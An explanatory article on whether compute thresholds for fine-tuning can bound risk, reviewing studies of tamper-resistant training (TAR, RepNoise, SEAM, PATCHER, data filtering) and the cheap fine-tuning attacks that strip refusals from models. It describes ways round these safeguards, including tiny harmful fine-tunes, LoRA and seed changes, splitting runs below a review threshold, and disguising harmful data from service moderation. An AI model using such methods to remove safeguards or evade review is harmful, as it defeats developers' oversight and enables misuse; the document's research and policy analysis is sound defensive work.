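# Can tamper-resistant training make fine-tuning compute a bound on risk?

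## What a compute threshold for fine-tuning assumes

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of words. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and anyone with a copy of the final checkpoint effectively has the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on July 27, 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. A model that anyone can download has open weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run, copy and change it.

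The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on discharge letters so that it writes in the hospital's style. The hospital may not need the model's weights, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the result. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues in a policy brief that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

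Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 7 billion weights on a million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Fine-tuning compute is the number of FLOP used in a fine-tune.

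Training can also install safeguards, which are properties of the weights that limit harm. The most familiar is refusal, where the model declines to explain, for example, how to make a nerve agent. Another is ignorance, where the developer removes dangerous knowledge or never teaches it. Researchers often test for ignorance with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions are only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and a low score is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that scored at guessing level in the standard question format but did much better when the researchers asked it the same questions in a chat format.

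### A rule that goes by size

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and reviews it for dangerous abilities and willingness to help with crimes. In June, an employee fine-tunes it on a few thousand customer-service conversations. Reviews take time and skilled people, and a large developer may fine-tune the same model hundreds of times. So the developer adopts a change threshold, a rule that requires a new safety review only when a change exceeds a stated size, here T FLOP. The employee's run uses less than T FLOP, so the developer relies on the March review and puts the new version into use. Some laws and company policies contain rules of this general kind.

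There is a decent case for such a rule. The developer can calculate a run's compute before it starts, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and one would expect new abilities to come from large training runs. But the March review covered only one set of weights. Extending it to a different set assumes that no fine-tune below T could have changed the verdict.

It helps to write that assumption down exactly. Take some harmful change H, for instance "the model now answers most requests for weapons instructions". Consider every method of modifying the weights that produces H and leaves the model useful. The smallest compute that any of these methods needs is the least attack compute for H, or L(H) for short. Since changes of size T or less skip the review, the condition is:

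> T bounds the risk of H only if T < L(H).

If T is at or above L(H), at least one fine-tune that produces H does not have to be reviewed. A threshold below L(H) is a risk bound, meaning that no method in scope can produce H with less compute than the threshold. A review normally covers many harms, and T has to be below the least attack compute for every one of them, so the harm that takes the least compute to produce determines how high T can be.

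The clause about usefulness is needed because wrecking a model takes little compute and is not the risk a safety review is meant to assess. In *TamperBench*, a toolkit for attacking open models in a standard way, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. When they dropped the condition on ability, some models scored as very harmful but may no longer have been capable enough to give anyone practical help.

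### Attacks give upper limits, thresholds need lower ones

If a tester produces H using 10¹⁸ FLOP, then L(H) is at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and no later experiment can raise this upper bound. If another tester produces H using 10¹⁵ FLOP, the bound falls by a factor of a thousand.

If the tester spends 10¹⁸ FLOP and fails, that shows only that this method failed on these data, with these hyperparameters (training settings, such as how far each step moves the weights) and this random seed (the number that fixes chance elements, such as the order of the data). L(H) could still be 10¹⁵. One working example establishes that L(H) is no higher than the compute it used. Establishing that L(H) is higher than T requires ruling out every method that uses T or less compute, including methods nobody has invented yet, and no number of failed attempts does that. So experiments can show that a given T is too high,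 but they cannot in the same way show that it is low enough. As more people try, the best known upper limit on L(H) can fall but not rise.

Still, if many competent people have tried an attack and failed, that is some reason to think it is hard, and engineers certify real products on similar evidence. Qi and colleagues (2024) give the example of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They urge developers of AI safeguards to limit their claims in the same way, by stating which attacks are in scope, searching thoroughly within that scope, and claiming nothing beyond it.

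That is good advice for a durability evaluation, which tests how much modification a safeguard survives, but it helps less with a change threshold. The threshold depends only on the size of a change, so it exempts any method that uses less compute than T. The safety claim behind the threshold therefore has to cover all of those methods, and the developer cannot limit the claim to the attacks in its own test. A company could write a narrower rule that exempts small changes only when they follow an approved recipe on approved data, but that rule would rely much more on the recipe and the data, and less on the compute figure.

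There is also some evidence of how misleading a failed attack can be. A test's attack budget is the steps, data, compute and number of attempts it allows the attacker. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of the field that found papers on defences often report resistance to budgets of thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, where each step is one update of the weights. When other researchers attacked the same sort of defence, the best defences held for several hundred steps.

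### How little it takes in an ordinary model

Researchers have known since 2023 that a very small fine-tune can remove refusals from models without special protection. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author as the durability study, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Before and after each fine-tune, the model received 330 harmful instructions, thirty from each of eleven categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The figures below are the share of answers with the worst grade before and after fine-tuning.

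| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless public data set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a harmless public data set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

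(The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with different data sets.)

Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI's prices. On Llama, the same attack took five training steps. If each example was 500 tokens long, which is probably an overestimate, those steps used about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Meta had trained the model on about 2 trillion tokens, so the attack used roughly one 80-millionth of the original training compute. It took the model from almost never complying with harmful requests to complying half the time.

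The results from the harmless data sets are in some ways a bigger problem for a change threshold. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions and answers, of the kind people use to make a model more helpful. One pass over either data set weakened both models' refusals. The researchers suggest this may be because the model partly forgets its safety training as it learns something else, or because training for helpfulness conflicts with training for refusal.

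Compute was also a poor guide to the damage. Going from 10 to 100 harmful examples multiplied the compute by about ten but changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate by only three percentage points. With Alpaca, extra passes over the data did not necessarily increase the damage. A higher learning rate (which scales each update) and smaller batches generally did, though neither has much effect on the number of operations per pass. Repair seems to take about as little compute as damage. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single safety example fully restored safety in the five fine-tuned models tested, regardless of how many harmful examples had been used. A tiny fine-tune can thus make a model respond quite differently to requests for help with a crime.

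GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are old models, but nothing since suggests that ordinary safety training has become harder to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several results from the years in between, including one by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the ten times larger Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute. In February 2026, *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduced the training data to one prompt. Microsoft's security blog (2026) reports that training on a single, fairly mild prompt undid the safety training of 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion weights, from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. In GPT-OSS-20B, compliance rose across every category of a standard test of harmful requests, though the prompt belonged to only one. Training on one prompt still takes more than one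 step because the process repeats, and the blog post gives no FLOP figure, so it is unclear whether the attack took less compute than those in 2023.

Yong and colleagues evaluated a much larger model, Kimi K2.5. It was the strongest open-weight language model in April 2026, according to *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an article on the technology site Nexairi Mentis that summarises their evaluation. They found that an expert with less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work could cut the model's refusals on a standard test from 100% to 5%, while keeping nearly all of its capabilities. $500 is far more than 20 cents, but it is negligible next to the cost of training such a model.

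In the widest survey, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models of up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 configurations for each pairing of attack and model. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and threw out any result where the model lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened.

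For the loss of refusals in a small ordinary model, L(H) is at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A threshold below that would trigger a review of practically every fine-tune, so the developer might as well drop it and review them all.

### Honest users and determined attackers

Whether T < L(H) must be a strict requirement, as assumed so far, depends on who is doing the fine-tuning. In 2024, Qi and colleagues distinguished an average-case safety problem, where an ordinary user may remove a safeguard by accident, from a worst-case security problem, where the developer wants to stop any adversary from removing it on purpose.

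The employee with the customer-service data belongs to the average case. A threshold can be useful here without meeting the condition, as long as honest people rarely reach H by accident. One can check this by testing a sample of the fine-tunes that fell under T and counting how many came out worse. The Alpaca and Dolly results are not encouraging, but there are partial remedies. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, which lowered the rate of worst-grade answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Microsoft advises teams that adapt a model to run safety evaluations alongside the usual tests of capability. A quick safety evaluation after every fine-tune, whatever its size, would probably catch much of the accidental damage to refusals.

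In the worst case, somebody is looking for the route to H that takes the least compute, so the average compute needed is not a useful measure. An outsider who has downloaded open weights won't submit the fine-tuned model for review, whatever T is. For the outsider, L(H) is the compute needed for misuse. It matters to the developer before release, when the developer decides whether publishing the weights is safe.

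A malicious insider at the developer can evade the threshold because they know T and can plan a run that stays below it. They can also make dozens of attempts, each under T, and keep the one that works. Unless the rule adds up successive runs, none of them triggers a review, and the final version is released under the March approval. A customer of a fine-tuning service is in a similar position, except that the provider sees the data and may notice something. In the 2023 study, neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of the ten examples in the third row of the table.

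Against an insider, then, T < L(H) has to hold as written, and in ordinary models it does not hold for any T that a developer would find convenient. The remaining option is to raise L(H), which tamper-resistant training aims to do by keeping a safeguard in place when someone later modifies the weights. It cannot raise L(H) without limit because, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The most such training can do is make undoing them sufficiently onerous. That could be enough for a change threshold if somebody can show that even the attack requiring the least compute requires more than T.

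## Developers' own tests of models trained to resist fine-tuning

The best-known method for raising L(H) is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They considered an attacker who has the weights and enough compute for 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They excluded attackers with a significant fraction of the original training compute, because those attackers could train a model without safeguards from scratch.

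TAR is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training so that it learns to withstand the attack. The attacks are usually hostile inputs, but in TAR they are changes to the model's weights, as Mantas Mazeika, one of its developers, explains in a talk also titled *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

### How TAR training works

In the main experiments, the team tried to remove knowledge of one dangerous subject from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, in a way that would last. For biosecurity, they assembled a "forget" text covering the biology they wanted the model to lose and a "retain" text covering other biology and everyday instructions.

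The team began with a safeguard called Random Mapping. For each token in the forget text, they drew a fixed random vector and trained the model until its internal activations at that token pointed the same way as the vector. They also trained it on the retain text at the same time to preserve its other abilities. The resulting model scored 27.3% on the biosecurity questions of WMDP, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought the score back to 61.6% on average.

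The second phase is meant to supply the staying power. It repeats the following loop:

1. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Compute a loss (an error score that training tries to reduce) on forget text that the simulated attack did not use. The loss is low if the copy is still ignorant.
3. Work out how to shift the original weights so that this loss would be lower after such an attack.
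4. Work out how to shift the original weights so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.
5. Add the two shifts, update the original weights once, and throw the copy away.

The team made 750 of these outer updates, each with 64 simulated attack steps. That makes 48,000 steps in total, about a hundred times as many as in one of their standard test attacks.

Two shortcuts made this computationally feasible. In step 3, the team calculated the best shift for the attacked copy and applied it to the original, as if the attack had merely added a constant to the weights. This avoided tracing how a small change in the original weights carries through all 64 attack steps, which an exact answer would require. They also computed the loss at several points along each attack, for example at every fourth step, so that a single 64-step attack could be used in place of many shorter ones.

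The simulated attacks for biosecurity had six variants, which combined three choices of data with two learning rates. Two of the data choices were sets of forget text, and the third switched from retain text to forget text partway through.

In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

> λ_TR · E[ ℓ_TR( attack(θ); D_TR ) ] + λ_retain · ℓ_retain( θ; D_retain )

where:

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that results when an attacker fine-tunes θ.
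- E is the average over attacks drawn at random from the simulated set.
- D_TR is the held-out forget text, and ℓ_TR is the tamper-resistance loss on it after the attack.
- D_retain is the retain text, and ℓ_retain is the loss that preserves ordinary ability. It has two parts, the usual error in predicting the next token and the squared distance between the model's internal activations and those it had before this phase began.
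- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each part counts. For biosecurity the team used 4 and 1.

The choice of ℓ_TR mattered a great deal. An attacker's fine-tune minimises cross-entropy, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Tamirisa and colleagues found two faults in the obvious defence, which is to raise cross-entropy after the attack, as earlier researchers had done with other kinds of model. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the training can diverge. The training also met its objective by making the attacker's loss enormous in the first few steps of the simulated attack. The loss then fell quickly and stayed low, so the defence would hardly have hindered a real attacker.

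TAR's developers therefore maximised entropy instead of the attacker's loss. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over every possible next token i, and it measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. It peaks at log V, where V is the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. The model then predicts the next token no better than chance, so the attacker's loss is high as well. Maximising entropy probably worked better because entropy has an upper limit. A very high value early in the attack cannot make up for a low value later, so training can only improve the average by raising entropy at more of the steps. By the end of TAR training, entropy stayed high throughout the simulated attack, and the attacker's loss was flat.

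### Twenty-six attacks and what they had in common

The team then ran 26 attacks on the finished biosecurity model, each lasting 500 steps and repeated with three random seeds. They varied the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into updates), the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size (the number of examples in each step) and the data. Two of the attacks used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The team also ran 24 attacks on each of the chemical and cyber versions.

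The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing scores 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous text. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, excluding those close to the forbidden subject.

| WMDP subject | No defence | RMU before → after attacks | TAR before → after attacks | General ability, no defence → TAR |
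|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

In biosecurity, the attacks recovered about 86% of the accuracy that RMU had removed and about 17% of what TAR had removed. TAR resisted the attacks far better than any other method in the comparison. The next best, an unlearning method called LLMU, had 61.3% accuracy after the attacks.

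The last column shows that general ability fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. In the biosecurity model, it fell by 19% of the original score before any attack. An attack that did this much damage would fail the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues set. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised general ability to 62.5%, but it also raised WMDP accuracy after the attacks to 39.9%.

Most of the 26 attacks also resembled the attacks simulated in training. Twenty used one of the text collections from the simulated attacks, and only two used forget text from a source not used in TAR training. Every attack used one of three learning rates, two of which were the rates in the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues report that the defence was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the training range, and conclude that its reliability depends on which attacks the developers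 simulate.

The average also doesn't show which attacks worked. It could be near 35% if every attack restored a little knowledge, or if 22 attacks restored none and four restored all of it. The actual results are somewhere in between, with most attacks ending near the guessing level. But an insider who knows that LoRA works will use it, so the average understates the risk from that insider.

Where TAR kept WMDP accuracy low, the attack usually ruined the model's general ability too. The team accepts this as a successful defence because keeping the model useful is the attacker's job, which is consistent with the definition of L(H). It is less acceptable when an honest biologist ruins the model by fine-tuning it on data that overlap with the forget text. Fine-tuning on unrelated material seems to be safe. When the team trained the biosecurity model on economics texts, its economics score rose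 from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

TAR did much worse at protecting refusals. The team replaced the entropy loss with one that rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack, and made 100 outer updates instead of 750. They then ran five fine-tuning attacks, each consisting of ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Afterwards, hostile prompts from the standard HarmBench test succeeded 63.9% of the time, against 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct after the same attacks. Before any fine-tuning, the prompts succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model, more than double the 14.7% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The team says it was not trying to lower the success rate before fine-tuning, and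 suggests combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the abstract of the 2024 version, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and in the introduction they put the limit at 5,000 steps. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they reduced the claim to hundreds of steps.

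The TAR team explains the change in an appendix. Qi and colleagues had found in their 2024 durability study that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order in which the attack went through its data. The TAR team investigated and found a software fault. They had set different random seeds for different runs, but the library that fed the data to the model overrode these with a default seed. As a result, the test attacks used only data orders already used in training.

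The developers corrected the fault and repeated one 1,000-step attack five times, changing only the seed. In all five runs, the attacker made no progress for about 500 steps, after which the runs diverged. An earlier plot of a single attack shows much stronger resistance, with the attacker's loss never falling below 7 in 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in 1,100. The same attack broke LLMU in fewer than 20 steps.

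The team also found that one of its retain data sets contained a lot of forget material, so prompting alone could extract that knowledge. They cleaned the data, trained new models with the same settings, and no longer saw the problem.

The team deserves some credit for publishing all this, but fixing the code does not solve the problem that seeds pose for a compute threshold. Shuffling the data differently takes no effort and changes how long the safeguard lasts, so an insider can try one seed after another. The revised tests used three seeds per attack, which gives a reasonable average but little information about how quickly the best of a hundred seeds would break the safeguard.

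### Representation Noising

A different approach is to leave the attacker less to recover. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes evidence that ordinary safety training often adds only a thin wrapper around abilities that remain in the model, which would explain why so little fine-tuning brings them back. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) built *Representation Noising* (RepNoise) on this idea. Their training objective has three parts:

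> ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The first term is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The middle term measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random noise, so minimising it makes them resemble noise. The last term is the prediction error on harmful answers, with a minus sign so that minimising the whole expression makes the model worse at producing such answers. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

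RepNoise differs from simpler methods in its noise part. When the researchers left it out, the model resisted weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, probably because the harmful material was still in the earlier layers. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and Llama-2-7b-Chat has 32. In another test, the researchers froze the first ten layers during the defence training, and the defence vanished completely.

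Rosati and colleagues define resistance in almost the same way as L(H), but in training steps instead of FLOP. A good defence maximises the smallest number of steps with which an attack can succeed. Their main test ran six attacks and did not measure that minimum. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates, and a classifier then scored the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. The attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With the RepNoise defence, the score after the attacks was between 0.08 and 0.13. The defence reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, only from 46% to 45%. It also resisted attacks with kinds of harm that the researchers had left out of the defence training.

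Those results look better than TAR's, but Rosati and colleagues acknowledge limits. Higher learning rates or more data can still defeat RepNoise, and a thorough hyperparameter search finds attacks that work. The unfamiliar kinds of harm also came from the same data set as the familiar ones. When the researchers attacked with a different data set, the harmful instructions from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, the defence could break. This is a serious limit in practice because they think a developer is unlikely to have data that closely matches an attacker's.

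The researchers also trained the RepNoise model on a harmless task, turning data into text, before running their weakest attack. With one of the five harmless data sets, the score after the attack was 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training. They suggest that more harmless fine-tuning might undo the defence. If so, the compute needed for a harmful fine-tune would depend on any fine-tuning others had already done, which matters for rules that look at each fine-tune separately.

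### SEAM and self-destruction

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method intended to make harmful training ruin the model rather than to slow that training.

The mechanism depends on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and fine-tuning moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Call the gradient on harmful data g_a and the gradient on harmless data g_b. If an attacker takes one step with learning rate η, the weights move by −η·g_a, and the loss on harmless data changes by approximately

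> −η · (g_a · g_b)

where g_a · g_b is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. In an ordinary model the two have enough in common that learning harmful answers does little damage elsewhere. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposite directions. The expression is then positive, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

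Wang and colleagues added two more terms to the training objective. One raises the model's initial loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and damages the model more along the way. The other trains the model to refuse, which also turned out to keep it stable.

The standard attack on SEAM used 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps, at learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Weak attacks failed to make the protected Llama-2-7b harmful. Strong attacks lowered its average score on four general tests from about 51% to below 30%, close to chance on some tests. The researchers counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeded 10% while its general score stayed above 30%. By that criterion, no attack in their main series succeeded, including those that used LoRA or different optimisers.

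One attack elsewhere in their results does meet the criterion. To test whether the protection carried over to new subjects, the researchers trained SEAM on seven of the fourteen kinds of harm in their data and attacked with the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 11.7%, just over the 10% threshold, and the general score stayed at 49.7%. The unprotected model reached 27.1% under the same attack. Still, this attack came closer to producing a harmful, working model than any of the attacks at high learning rates. In another test, the researchers mixed harmful examples into harmless data. When a fifth of the mixture was harmful, harmfulness reached 9.5%, half a point below the threshold, and the model was otherwise intact.

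An attacker who wrecks a copy of the model loses only the compute for that run and can start again from the original with a lower learning rate or a different data mixture. Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against a few adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to work around it. In one, the attacker trained on harmless tasks alongside the harmful data to keep the model useful, and they report that SEAM still worked. They leave to future work attacks properly optimised to gain a harmful skill while keeping the model's other skills, and they have not tested SEAM on very large models.

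### Longer rehearsals in 2025 and 2026

The newer methods mostly follow TAR in simulating attacks during training, but differ in how they produce the attacks. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) trains a second network to generate malicious LoRA updates directly while the model learns to withstand them, so the simulated attacker improves as the defence does. Others have extended self-destruction. Wang and colleagues cite CTRAP, which trains a model to collapse into repeating a fixed token if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data, and Token Buncher, which defends against attackers who use reinforcement learning (training by reward) instead of examples.

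The most ambitious recent test comes from a team based largely at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) presents a method called PATCHER. The team argues that earlier defences, including AntiDote, mainly address attacks like LoRA that can change the model only in limited ways, and do badly when the attacker trains all the weights. TAR simulates attacks that train all the weights, but it needs a new simulation for every update of the defence, so longer simulations soon require too much compute.

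PATCHER saves compute by reusing each simulated attack for many training updates. The team fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 updates, they train the model to refuse harmful requests both at its current weights θ and at θ + δ, the weights it would have after the attack. They run this cycle fifteen times, simulating a new attack each time. The procedure took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

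They also offer a mathematical reason for simulating longer attacks. The shortcut that PATCHER shares with TAR produces an update that differs somewhat from the ideal one. If the real attack has n steps and the simulated one m, with m no larger than n, the relative error σ satisfies approximately

> σ ≤ η · ( M₋ · n + M₊ · G · (n − m) )

Here η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and the safe loss can change, and G limits the size of the harmful loss's gradient relative to the safe loss's. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the term with (n − m), but M₋ · n keeps growing with the length of the real attack, whatever the developer does. The derivation also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation. σ is an error in the developer's training signal, so even a very small σ would not show how much compute an attacker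 needs.

In the main test, the team attacked a protected version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, for 2,000 steps. After the attack, a model with ordinary safety training gave fully harmful answers to 56.0% of the prompts in one benchmark and the PATCHER model to 18.2%, which is the 67.5% relative reduction in attack success that the team headlines. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in the same comparison. When the Tsinghua-led team attacked with Toxic-DPO, the data set the TAR developers had used against refusals, the success rate on that benchmark was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% without. A defence that loses most of its effect when the attacker downloads a different public data set can't support a bound meant to cover every method. The protection also weakened as the attacker's data set grew, and simulating attacks longer than 300 steps brought little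 further benefit.

### The budgets in compute

PATCHER's 2,000 steps can't be compared directly with TAR's 500, because the compute per step differs. The TAR team's attacks mostly used 64 examples per step, while PATCHER's used four, on a much smaller model. A change threshold is measured in FLOP, so the table converts the budgets to FLOP with the usual rule of thumb. The conversion assumes 256 tokens per example, the length to which the TAR team truncated examples in one of its data sets. The results could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

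| Method | Weights in the model | Attack | Examples processed | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 8 billion | 500 steps of 64 examples | 32,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| RepNoise | 7 billion | one pass over the larger data set | 10,000 | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| PATCHER | 1.5 billion | 2,000 steps of 4 examples | 8,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| SEAM | 7 billion | 250 steps of 4 examples | 1,000 | 1 × 10¹⁶ |

PATCHER's attack thus used about a twentieth as much compute as TAR's. By default, it also mixed 200 harmful examples with 800 harmless maths problems. A determined attacker would have no reason to dilute the harmful data except to hide it from a fine-tuning service.

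All four budgets are at least ten times the roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP that removed refusals from the ordinary Llama 2 model in 2023. Suppose, very generously, that surviving TAR's 26 attacks proved that no attack under 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP could work. A developer could then set T just below that figure for this model and this harm. That threshold would be modest but usable, because one pass over 3,000 customer-service conversations of 500 tokens each takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on a model of this size, so the employee's fine-tune would skip review.

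The developers' tests show that a safeguard withstood certain attacks, most of them similar to the ones used in its training, within a budget the developers chose. The tests do not establish that fine-tuning compute bounds risk. TAR's developers themselves list attacks within their chosen budget that partly or wholly worked.

### The case that weaknesses can be patched

The developers reply that they set out to show that progress is possible, and that a first success shouldn't be mistaken for a finished product. When Tamirisa and colleagues started, some researchers considered the problem intractable. The team trained TAR models against simulated attacks of only 64 steps, and the models resisted many attacks of 500 steps. Resistance lasted longer as the team lengthened the simulations from 8 steps to 64, so developers can apparently increase protection by using more compute. PATCHER's results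 show the same pattern up to 300 steps.

Encouragingly, TAR's developers also found that repairing one weakness improved average resistance to other attacks. An early version of TAR failed against an attack that mixed forget text and retain text in sequence, so the team added an attack of this type to the simulations. Average WMDP accuracy then fell from 58.7% to 29.7% under the two test attacks of this kind, and from 44.9% to 35.2% across all 26 attacks. Accuracy under the other 24 must therefore have fallen by about eight points on average. The team expects that the same approach would fix the weaknesses against LoRA and unusual learning rates, though they did not demonstrate this.

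Patching helps less once a company has published the weights, because it cannot recall them. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that any defence that someone later breaks stays broken. A company that keeps its model in-house can retrain it when a tester reports a new attack and replace the old checkpoint. But until the company hears of the attack, an insider who has found the same weakness can use it in a fine-tune that skips review.

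## Developers' own tests of models never taught the dangerous material

The defences described so far start with a model that already has a dangerous ability and try to stop an attacker from recovering it. A developer can instead keep the ability out of the model, so that an attacker has to teach the model the missing material. That takes data, and training on each token takes compute. If every attacker needs some minimum amount of data, every attacker also needs a minimum amount of compute, which is the kind of lower limit on L(H) that a change threshold requires.

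*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) suggests that two models can do equally badly on test questions and still have very different values of L(H), depending on whether their weights ever held the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which had copied the same predictions but started from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern with arithmetic.

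### Filtering the training data

The largest test of this approach comes from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model read 15,231 papers on the subjects that WMDP's biosecurity questions cover and extracted technical terms that seldom occur in ordinary text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. A program then searched every training document for them. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in.
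2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and scored how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a low cut-off were dropped.

The "strong" filter skips the second stage and drops every document with two or more of the terms. The "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contain more science. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In a check on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

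Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent before any attack.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biosecurity, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

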